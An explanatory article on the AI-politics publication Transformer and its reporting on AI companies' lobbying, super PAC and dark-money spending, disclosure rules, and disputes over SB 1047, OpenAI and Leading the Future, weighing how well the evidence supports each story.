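# Transformer's reporting on AI industry lobbying and election spending

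## Transformer and the rules on disclosing political money

Transformer is an online publication about the politics of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, edits it. Its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that funds reporting on AI. Since 2024 Transformer has covered the money that AI companies, their investors and their opponents spend on American policy and elections. The sums have grown quickly. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign-finance law, counts over $180m in donations from AI developers, executives and investors ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections.

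That money went to two sorts of organisation. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must name its donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may do some political work and need not name its donors publicly, so its spending is often called "dark money". The two networks Transformer covers most each include both types of organisation. Leading the Future opposes most state regulation of AI and gets money from investors and from the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its rival, Public First, favours safeguards and gets money from Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

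### Who pays for Transformer

Hashim started Transformer in 2024 while he was journalist in residence at Tarbell. In September 2025 Transformer announced that it was expanding from a mostly one-person weekly newsletter into a team, with Jasper Jackson of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor, Celia Ford as a reporter and Jamie Condliffe in charge of a new opinion section. Veronica Irwin, who writes about the 2026 elections, joined later. The readership is small. The Tarbell Center reported a little over 6,000 subscribers in a September 2025 fundraising appeal. In an April 2026 job advertisement, Transformer reported over 11,000, with particular growth in Washington, and a newsroom of four.

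Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the primary funder. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26m given to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, gave $2.1m. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism projects, gave about $593,000. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a serious danger. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, gave $150,000. Its *Tarbell* (2025) assigns that grant to Tarbell's awards for outside journalists and does not mention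 Transformer.

The standards page also says that funders have no part in choosing stories and "do not review or influence the content, conclusions, or framing" of the reporting. Articles about a funder must disclose the relationship, staff may not own individual shares in companies they cover, and anyone an article criticises gets a chance to respond before publication. Transformer takes no advertising. It claims the same independence from Tarbell, but Hashim sits on Tarbell's leadership team, so the newsroom is less separate from Tarbell than from the donors.

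### The criticism of its position

Nathan Leamer, executive director of Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, made the bluntest attack on Transformer's funding and staff ties. Early in 2026, Transformer asked him about tax returns connected with another of his projects. In his answer, published in Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, he said that Transformer, its editor and its staff had taken money from or worked for Open Philanthropy, the Center for Effective Altruism and Tarbell, all of them "committed to an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI".

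The first half of Leamer's statement is largely right. Coefficient Giving is the main funder, and Transformer's staff page lists Hashim's earlier job as head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism. Leamer offered no evidence for the second half, which concerns motive. Transformer does say it sees a real chance that society is close to transformative AI and that such systems could pose large-scale risks, but that is quite different from wanting the United States to fall behind. Beside Leamer's statement, the article linked to a full list of donors to Transformer and Tarbell, and it noted that Leamer did not supply such a list for his own three organisations when asked. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the funding shapes the coverage.

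A better version of the complaint is about which subjects get covered. Donors don't need to pick stories if the publisher has already told them what it will look into, and Tarbell's fundraising appeal named Leading the Future as an example of the lobbying that journalists should investigate. The Future of Life Institute's grant also lists lobbying on AI policy among its topics. Leamer did not raise a further problem. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, described Open Philanthropy as a foundation with ties to Anthropic, which is the best-known backer of the rival network, Public First. A newsroom in this position could report every figure about Leading the Future correctly and still mislead its readers by scrutinizing Public First less.

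The evidence on Transformer's neutrality is mixed. Hashim's article on the launch of Leading the Future, *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, summed up the network's aim as a plan to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians", which is hardly neutral. But *What the first AI elections tell us*, from March 2026, pointed out that two candidates whom Public First supported had little public record on AI. The same edition examined the weak points in the account that Alex Bores, a New York candidate who wrote that state's AI safety law, gave of leaving the data company Palantir. It also disclosed, next to an item about a declaration organised by the Future of Life Institute, that the institute funds Transformer's publisher.

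Tarbell has drawn similar objections over its fellowships, which pay the salaries of young reporters at other outlets. In late 2025 OpenAI complained to NBC News that a Tarbell fellow had written its story on OpenAI's legal threats against critics, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC added a disclosure. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics, as one would expect of reporters hired to cover AI. It also quoted Tarbell as saying that it selects for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". But an advertisement for the fellowship on a forum for effective altruists said that ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". Tarbell's director, Cillian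 Crosson, told Tani that fellows and their host newsrooms have total autonomy. Tani credited the fellows with scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but still thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by an organization with a point of view.

This is more relevant to the tone and selection of Transformer's stories about money than to the figures in them. Many of these figures come from public filings, which anyone, including Leamer, can look up.

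### Fairshake and the two networks

The model for AI election spending came from cryptocurrency. Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by crypto companies, spent about $135m in 2024 with its affiliates, according to Transformer's article on the launch of Leading the Future. It raised money early and let politicians know about it, then helped friendly candidates in both parties and attacked several critics. A person familiar with the approach told the New Yorker that "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Many of the advertisements never mentioned crypto. One called a candidate a liar and a bully, and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from the drug and oil industries. The subject of the advertisement hardly mattered because it was also meant to warn other politicians that they might be targeted next.

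Fairshake won almost all the races it entered, which Transformer took as a sign that such spending gets results. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Irwin made this point about Leading the Future in March 2026, after two Texas Republicans it had backed won primaries that were never close. The friendlier Congress after 2024 is better evidence that the spending works, though it is hard to tell how much Fairshake contributed to it. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a non-profit that monitors corporate influence, predicted at the time that other industries would copy the strategy.

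Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and said it had more than $100m. Its founding backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. It is run by two political consultants, Josh Vlasto, who had been Fairshake's spokesman, and Zac Moffatt, a co-founder of the Republican firm Targeted Victory. At launch, it promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose the rest, in primaries as well as general elections. Writing that week, Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, interpreted this as a plan to defeat candidates who favour stricter rules. The network works through a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. Build American AI campaigns for preemption, meaning a federal law or order that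 overrides state laws on AI. It is disputed how far OpenAI itself supports the network. By October 2026, some of the founding backers had become less supportive. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that Brockman had pulled a $25m donation and that Conway regretted giving at all.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months after Leading the Future launched, to counter that network and support candidates who want safeguards on AI. Its 501(c)(4), Public First Action, passes money to super PACs, chiefly Jobs and Democracy on the Democratic side and Defending Our Values on the Republican side. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, lists a $1m gift from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and millions of dollars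 from Anthropic to the non-profit, on the condition that none of the company's money goes to elections. The network has also tried to win over the right with a $15m effort to build support for safeguards among Republicans, reported in July 2026 in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Transformer describes Public First as a safety group, but Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic's gifts in the same industry total as those of Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman.

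### What the filings disclose

Federal lobbying reports are due twenty days after each quarter ends. A company with its own lobbyists reports roughly what it spent, and an outside lobbying firm reports what each client paid. Both must name the lobbyists, the issues (usually with bill numbers) and the chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to say which members of Congress they met, what position they took or how much they spent on each bill. A report can therefore show that a company lobbied on an AI bill but not whether it wanted the bill to pass. People don't have to register if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their time for a client. States set their own rules for lobbying their legislatures, where much of the fight over AI has taken place.

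Super PACs must disclose their spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) much sooner than their income. An independent expenditure is spending that urges a vote for or against a candidate without coordination with any campaign. Once a super PAC's independent expenditures on a race reach $10,000, it must report them within 48 hours. In the last weeks before a vote, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. A super PAC doesn't have to name donors who give more than $200 in a year until its next regular report, which may be monthly or quarterly in an election year and half-yearly otherwise. Nobody could therefore check Leading the Future's launch figure of $100m against a filing until the end of January 2026. In March Transformer put the super PAC's fundraising at more than $50m, so the launch figure may have included pledges, or money for the non-profit arm.

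The same lag recurred in the autumn. Building the Future, a pro-data-centre super PAC set up by Leading the Future, reported no donations up to the cut-off of 30 September. It then spent $400,000 on a race in South Carolina, so it must have raised some money after that date, as Hashim and Irwin observed. Anyone who gave to a super PAC in the final three weeks before the November vote could stay out of the public reports until December.

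Even a complete and punctual FEC report lists only a super PAC's direct donors. If a 501(c)(4) funds a super PAC, the report lists the 501(c)(4) and not its own donors. In March 2026 Anthropic was the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, but outsiders cannot tell from FEC reports whose money a non-profit passed on, or whether it kept to a donor's conditions. The reports also list the companies a super PAC pays, but usually not the people those companies then pay. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says that Leading the Future routed more than $30m through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

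A 501(c)(4) files a public annual tax return, Form 990. The full form lists total income and spending, the names and pay of directors, the larger grants and the best-paid contractors. Transformer used these details to follow money from the non-profit behind one of Leamer's projects to a consultancy. The public copy leaves out donors' names, and small groups may file a shorter form with less detail. A group that uses the calendar year has until May 2027 to file for 2026, and an automatic extension moves the deadline to November 2027, a year after the 2026 election.

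Some spending can largely escape disclosure under all three systems. Early in 2026 Transformer reported that Leamer had overseen a $10m advertising campaign for preemption. If such advertisements promote a policy and name no candidate, they do not count as election spending and do not have to be reported to the FEC. The lobbying rules also exclude most appeals to the general public. The cost would appear only on the tax return, many months later, possibly within a larger total and without the donors' names.

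## What lobbying reports, tax returns and donor filings showed

### Meta's lobbyists in 2024

Meta, which owns Facebook and builds the Llama AI models, had 30 lobbyists working on AI in the first quarter of 2024. Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army* based this count on federal lobbying reports that mentioned AI. Fifteen of the lobbyists were Meta employees and fifteen worked for outside firms. The article counts seven firms but names only six. A year earlier, Meta had no outside lobbyists working on AI. Two of the 30 were former aides to Chuck Schumer, who was leading the Senate's work on AI, and a third, Rick Dearborn, had been a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House.

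The article compared Meta with other companies and with two groups that campaign on the dangers of AI:

| Organisation | Lobbyists on AI | Total lobbying spending, first quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 68 | $2,557,764 |
| Meta | 30 | $7,640,000 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 23, of whom 8 worked only on self-driving cars | $3,650,000 |
| OpenAI | 11 | $340,000 |
| Anthropic | 5 | $100,000 |
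| Center for AI Safety and Center for AI Policy | 10 | $187,501 |

The right-hand column covers lobbying on every subject. Of Meta's $7.64m, $315,000 went to the outside firms that reported working on AI, and $631,250 went to 14 firms that reported only other issues. The remaining $6,693,750 was for Meta's in-house lobbying, which companies don't have to break down by issue. A lobbyist would count as an AI lobbyist even after spending only one afternoon on an AI bill and the rest of the quarter on privacy.

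The AI share therefore can't be calculated. If none of the in-house money went on AI, the share was at most 4% of the total, and possibly less, because the outside firms' reports listed other subjects alongside AI. If all of the in-house money went on AI, the share could have been as high as 92%. Transformer thought a substantial fraction of the in-house spending was probably on AI. That is plausible, given that 15 of Meta's own staff were lobbying on it, but it is a guess, and the article called its method imperfect.

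The article also claimed that Meta's AI lobbying was "significantly" larger than most others'. This is true of the number of lobbyists, although Microsoft had more than twice as many, but it is less clear for money. The only Meta spending that Transformer could tie to AI work, $315,000, was slightly less than OpenAI's entire lobbying budget and about half of the $635,000 that Microsoft paid to outside firms working on AI. The safety groups were much smaller than the large technology companies, but they were not much smaller than OpenAI, and they outspent Anthropic.

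Lobbying reports don't record positions, so Transformer inferred Meta's position from public statements by two executives, Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun, who had both argued against strict regulation. Meta and its lobbying firms did not comment on the record.

### Lobbying totals in 2026

These figures are mostly of historical interest now that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown so much. Axios reported lobbying totals for the first quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and for the second in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

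| Company | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.64m | $7.1m | $5.99m |
| Anthropic | $0.1m | $1.6m | nearly $2m |
| OpenAI | $0.34m | $1m | $1.2m |

In early 2024 Meta spent 76 times as much on lobbying as Anthropic. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent about three times as much. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported that Meta spent $5.9m in the third quarter, still the most of any large technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia in the same quarter at about $7.5m, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total higher than the sum of the companies' separately reported figures, so POGO appears to have counted differently,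 and its figure doesn't belong in the same table as theirs.

Fortune (2026) counted 86 Meta lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, but that figure covers lobbyists on all subjects, so it can't be compared with the 30 from 2024. Meta's lobbying topics in the second quarter included child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI.

Anthropic's lobbying spending grew fastest, and the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic is also the main corporate backer of the network that wants more safeguards, so the rise in AI companies' lobbying does not necessarily reflect more lobbying against regulation. Some of the increase may have little to do with the debate over safeguards. Anthropic's reports for the first half of the year list defence procurement and export controls among the topics. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the acceptable uses of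 its models, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it.

### Targeted Victory and its former staff

Late in 2025, Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traced several of the consultants behind Leading the Future to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that had played a large part in the crypto industry's campaign. Targeted Victory's co-founder Zac Moffatt, who helps to run Leading the Future, had recently taken a senior post at the firm's parent company, Stagwell. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI was once Targeted Victory's vice president of public affairs. Company filings list Jill Barclay, a former managing director at the firm, as Build American AI's president. Another former Targeted Victory executive, Josh Arnold, had joined Andreessen Horowitz and registered to lobby on AI.

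These links are well documented but fairly ordinary. Political consultants often move between firms and campaigns, and Moffatt's partner, Josh Vlasto, came from Democratic politics. The article's best evidence that methods had carried over along with people was Build American AI's questionnaire asking candidates for their views on AI policy. Stand With Crypto, a group run by a Targeted Victory vice president, had scored candidates on their support for crypto, and Transformer said only that the questionnaire might lead to something similar. The article did not show any money going from Leading the Future to Targeted Victory.

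Early in 2026 Transformer did find payments to the consultancy, but from an older organisation. Besides Build American AI, Leamer runs the Digital First Project, which presents itself as a non-profit working on internet access and market-friendly policy but is not a legal entity. Leamer told Transformer that it was "a project within American Resolve", a 501(c)(4) that Stephen DeMaura set up in 2022, when he and Leamer were both vice presidents at Targeted Victory.

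In 2022 American Resolve raised $505,000 from undisclosed donors and spent $266,405. It paid $200,405 of that (75%) to Targeted Victory for "media consulting placement". The group reported no payroll. In 2023 it raised $547,000 and spent $399,473, including $344,038 (86%) paid to Targeted Victory for "media and field services". Its 2024 return lists $157,500 in total spending, with no breakdown. By then Tad Rupp, a Targeted Victory partner, ran the group, and Barclay was its secretary.

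The returns show that people from Targeted Victory set up and ran a non-profit that bought most of its services from Targeted Victory. The article's headline says that the non-profit sent the consultancy "most of its money". The payments made up 82% of what the non-profit spent over the two years, but only 52% of what it raised.

Transformer went further and wrote that American Resolve "appears to be a channel" for funding Targeted Victory. The payments are consistent with that, but they could also be innocent. A group with no staff has to hire outsiders to do its work, and a payment for placing media may include the price of the advertising space, which the consultancy would pass on to websites or broadcasters. The returns don't show how much Targeted Victory kept or whether it charged more than a competitor would have. All the itemised payments predate Leading the Future by at least a year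 and a half, so they don't show how Build American AI spends its money.

The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok. In early 2023, the Digital First Project ran advertisements about the dangers of TikTok. Transformer said the relationship raised questions about the project's independence, but it did not say that Meta paid for the advertisements, and American Resolve's donors are anonymous. American Resolve had also given $20,000 to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group where Leamer was a board member and DeMaura an officer. Transformer called this a potential conflict of interest.

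Leamer did not comment on the grant and referred Transformer to the two organisations. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance said it doesn't discuss grants. DeMaura, Rupp and Targeted Victory did not reply. Leamer explained the Digital First Project's status, but otherwise he mainly attacked Transformer's own funding and did not explain the payments.

### The search for Innovation Council Action's $100m

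American Resolve had filed tax returns, but Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) launched in March 2026, was too new to have done so. The group promised to spend $100m promoting President Trump's AI agenda. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, led it, and Trump's adviser David Sacks endorsed it. NBC News had reported that the White House disliked the industry's donations to Leading the Future, which supports both Democrats and Republicans, and the new group looked like a more loyal alternative.

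Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* describes Veronica Irwin's search in June of federal and state records and of political advertising on Meta and Google. She found no spending by the group. She did find that one of its directors, Charles Gantt, filed to dissolve it on 29 April and filed to undo the dissolution 11 minutes later. The next day he filed to close Innovation Council PAC, a committee formed the previous October that had listed the same website as the 501(c)(4).

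A spokesperson for the group replied that earlier reporting on its spending and structure "remains accurate" and had never been about that PAC. The spokesperson also suggested that someone had been trying to sell the story to other publications. Transformer said it had received no tip and had checked the FEC's site out of curiosity.

In June, the missing filings were good evidence that the group had stayed out of the federal primaries, but weak evidence that the $100m did not exist. If the group had bought advertisements urging people to vote for federal candidates, or given to a federal super PAC, a record should eventually appear. But money it had not spent, or had spent on promoting a policy, would appear only on its annual tax return. Irwin also pointed out that the group could have been saving the $100m for the general election.

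Three days after the general election, Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, wrote that the money "never materialized" and that Transformer still could not find any donations to other PACs. This is much better evidence than the June search, because the group would have had to report any large late purchase of federal election advertising within a day or two. It is still not conclusive, because a gift to another super PAC in the last weeks of the campaign might not have been public when Hashim wrote, and the tax return for 2026 is not due until 2027.

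Innovation Council Action sponsored a policy event with Breitbart News in August and registered a lobbyist in late October. The Midas Project, an AI advocacy group, has compiled evidence that paid influencers amplified some of Innovation Council Action's videos. Hashim's article also reported that a Utah filing lists two executives of Craft Ventures, Sacks' investment firm, among Innovation Council Action's three directors. Craft said that it was not a donor to the group or involved with it, and that its employees may sit on non-profit boards in a personal capacity. Innovation Council Action and the White House did not respond.

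### Public First Action's unnamed donors

In April 2026 Transformer made a similar complaint about the safety side, criticising Public First Action in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* for sending money to super PACs without naming its donors. This is some evidence against the charge that Transformer scrutinises only Leading the Future, particularly since the article linked the network's known donors to effective altruism, the movement Leamer accuses Transformer of serving.

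FEC reports showed that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5m to its super PACs. The group's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20m in February on the condition that none of it go towards influencing federal elections. The $5.5m must therefore have come from somebody else, but nobody outside the group knew who. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors.

The conclusion about the source of the $5.5m depends on Public First Action having kept to Anthropic's condition, which outsiders cannot check. Even if it did, the money could have come from one donor or from hundreds. Anthropic's gift could also have affected the elections indirectly. If its $20m paid for salaries and policy advertising, the group could send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs.

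FEC reports named the six people who had given to the super PACs directly, including two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren. The largest donor was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard", and that he had given to counteract the AI industry's political spending, especially Leading the Future's. The practice is common, as Transformer conceded, but Transformer argued that a group whose website lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue should do better than the standard. This is a fair point about consistency, although keeping donors anonymous is legal and, as Transformer also acknowledged, much less dangerous than keeping AI development secret.

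In July Anthropic gave another $20m. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the donation could not be used to influence any federal, state or local election. The same month, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Dario Amodei's personal gift, which was public because it went to a super PAC.

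FEC filings examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) show that by November Public First Action had given $15.4m to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9m to Defending Our Values and $1m to the Public First super PAC, a total of $24.3m. If Anthropic's conditions held for both gifts, other donors supplied at least that much, more than four times the amount Transformer calculated in April.

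### Whom Leading the Future pays

Transformer's April article contrasted this with Leading the Future, whose super PACs name their donors. Koltai puts the network's funding at $125m, from Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. The openness has limits. The Brockmans give as individuals, which allows OpenAI to say that it is staying out of the midterms. Perplexity is a government contractor and may not spend on elections, but it gave $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI. Build American AI does not name its donors, though Transformer judged that it was not the network's main tool for influencing elections. Even so, Leading the Future has been clearly more open than its rival about where its election money comes from.

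Leading the Future has been less open about where its money goes. Of the roughly $52m it had spent by November, $40m went in equal parts to its party arms, Think Big and American Mission. In May, Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that these two super PACs were hiding whom they paid. According to its *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big reported paying 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4m, to a company called Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission reported paying 94.4%, over $4.1m, to one called Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying advertisements on a large scale. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both companies' official addresses are mail centres.

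Super PACs don't usually have to name subcontractors, so the complaint depends on whether these two companies did the work themselves. Campaign Legal Center argues that they couldn't have, because new companies with no public presence could hardly provide such a wide range of campaign services. It says established firms must have done the work, and that the law requires the super PACs to name them. The circumstances are suspicious, but the evidence is indirect and the complaint remains an allegation. Campaign Legal Center's explanation of the motive is even more speculative. It suggests that consultants might not want people to know that they work against AI regulation, or for a network that supports both parties.

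Contractors' names matter less to most voters than donors' names, but they would help to settle whether any of the network's advertising money ends up with Targeted Victory, Moffatt's old firm. The stories about the firm left that question open, and if Campaign Legal Center is right, FEC reports cannot answer it.

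## What messages, interviews and campaign material showed

Filings show payments, but not whether a campaign's claims are true or whose interests its staff think they serve. Transformer has investigated those questions using public statements, advertisements, interviews and text messages. This evidence is harder to interpret than filings, and it supports some of the four main stories based on it much better than others.

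### Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill on AI models that cost more than $100m to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing over $500m in damage. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

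Andreessen Horowitz, which later helped found Leading the Future, was the bill's most vocal opponent. It hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and urged voters to lobby against the bill. In *Lies and deception* (2024), Transformer and the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely accused the firm of relying on "misleading claims and outright lies" and identified two claims as the most important falsehoods.

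One claim was that developers would have to "prove" that nobody could possibly use their models for any of the hazardous purposes the bill listed. This was false, because the bill at that point required "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reached the same conclusion about similar statements by several opponents. It also judged that the misrepresentation probably helped get the standard replaced with "reasonable care", which is likely to be less demanding but has centuries of case law behind it.

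The firm did not reply to Transformer, but it had already set out its defence in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. In it, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) quoted the bill's definition of reasonable assurance and complained that the definition covered only what the phrase did not mean. That is a sensible objection to a vague standard, but it doesn't show that the bill required proof.

The other claim was that an emergency shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, since developers can't switch off models that other people have downloaded. Transformer relied on Wiener's reply that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down "derivative models no longer in their control". Andreessen Horowitz answered in its letter that this limit applied only to derivatives, so the shutdown duty still covered every original model above the threshold.

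The bill's text partly supported both sides. An amendment of 20 June limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" and counted unmodified copies as derivatives, which fits Wiener's reading. But it also applied the duty to "a covered model" without that limit, which fits the firm's. Brookings examined the claim as made by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li and called it "more ambiguous" than the others. Transformer was too quick to call the claim false for the summer version of the bill. The final amendments added the missing limit, so opponents who repeated the claim after that could no longer point to the ambiguity.

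The firm's other arguments were mixed. It had said that the bill could make developers criminally liable, and Lovely and Transformer objected that this applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. The firm replied that developers would have to certify uncertain estimates of risk under penalty of perjury. Brookings pointed out that perjury requires a knowing falsehood and that the final bill dropped the penalty. The firm's argument about startups was weaker. In a letter to Wiener, it said that the bill would cover fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further) regardless of cost. But in the same letter, the firm quoted a minimum amount of computing power for fine-tuning and could name only three existing models that had used that much in training.

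Little evidence supports the word "lies", which implies that the firm knew its claims were false. The article's best example came from a different dispute. In November 2023 the firm told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how AI models work, had been "resolved". Martin Casado, one of its partners, later retracted the claim. Transformer treated the retraction as a confession, but people also retract honest mistakes.

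### Chris Lehane's methods

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set up Fairshake, the crypto campaign that Leading the Future copied. Before that, he defended Bill Clinton in the White House and fought local housing rules for Airbnb. *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile by the freelance journalist Issie Lapowsky that Transformer published in early 2026, draws on interviews with 18 people. When Leading the Future launched, Transformer quoted someone who had worked with Lehane at Airbnb as saying that "the goal was intimidation". Lehane described the approach more mildly in a talk at Amherst College, saying that people who attack you should pay "some type of price", at least by having their backers and motives exposed.

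Lapowsky saw the same style in OpenAI's behaviour after Lehane took over its policy work in August 2024. The company sent subpoenas to non-profits that opposed its plan to become a for-profit business, and a sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the AI safety group Encode. OpenAI said its legal team, not Lehane, handled the subpoenas, and Lapowsky acknowledged that Lehane's role in particular tactics is often hard to establish.

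In the clearest case, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California ballot measure on child safety, and OpenAI responded with a less extensive competing measure. The group called this a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo", but later agreed to a joint proposal. OpenAI confirmed that Lehane led the decision and attributed it to urgency about protecting children.

Some of Lehane's role in creating the super PAC Leading the Future is well documented. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that he, Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies. Lehane told WIRED in 2026 that he was "not involved" in running the super PAC and had given it no feedback since its launch. The Information had earlier reported that he "provides informal advice". The two accounts conflict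 if he was still giving advice after the launch.

### OpenAI's denials and Leamer's messages

In May 2026 OpenAI employees pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. OpenAI answered on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said it had never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It also said it neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations". Some employees welcomed the post. One researcher was pleased to have something to show congressional staff.

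Later that month, Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported messages that seemed to contradict this. On 3 May, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI had texted Transformer that he was "funded by four separate entities" for the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later how he divided the work with Lehane and the super PAC's two leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that he dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. He added that the two men ran Leading the Future, which funded his group.

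Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, denied that the super PACs or the affiliated non-profits had ever received money from OpenAI, and said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI denied that it or the Brockmans had given to Build American AI or been involved with it. It said that Lehane had been consulted when the super PAC was being set up but was not currently involved.

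In the messages, Leamer, the head of Build American AI, told a reporter that OpenAI was one of his funders, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI paid anything. He could have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, as people often use a company's name for the person who runs it. In the summary under its headline, Transformer wrote that Leamer had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", but the second message, as quoted, didn't name OpenAI. Readers have to combine the two messages to reach that meaning.

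Public records are consistent with the denials but don't prove them. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that federal filings list gifts of $12.5m each from Greg and Anna Brockman. But Build American AI's donors are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI ever donated to it. The denial about the Brockmans is also narrower than it sounds, because Leading the Future took their money and had passed $500,000 to Build American AI by the end of 2025. Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI among the donors in its industry-wide total, but that total doesn't show whether OpenAI gave to this network.

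The evidence for Transformer's new claim about Lehane is weaker than Leamer's messages. It consists of a rumour in AI policy circles that he had picked Vlasto to help lead Leading the Future, and the fact that neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. The claim would make sense, given Vlasto's past at Fairshake.

Transformer has a stronger complaint about what OpenAI left out. The June post said that employees may advise political organisations in their personal capacities, but didn't mention Lehane. That rule is reasonable for an engineer who volunteers on a campaign, but much less convincing when the executive in charge of the company's politics helps set up a political group in the company's own field.

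The article also suggested that Leading the Future was following OpenAI's policy changes. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stronger one, SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 too, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor, Alex Bores. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both bills, so that firm's influence alone doesn't easily explain the shift. The endorsements could still have been a low-risk way to look moderate before the midterms, particularly as Build American AI waited until SB 315 had passed.

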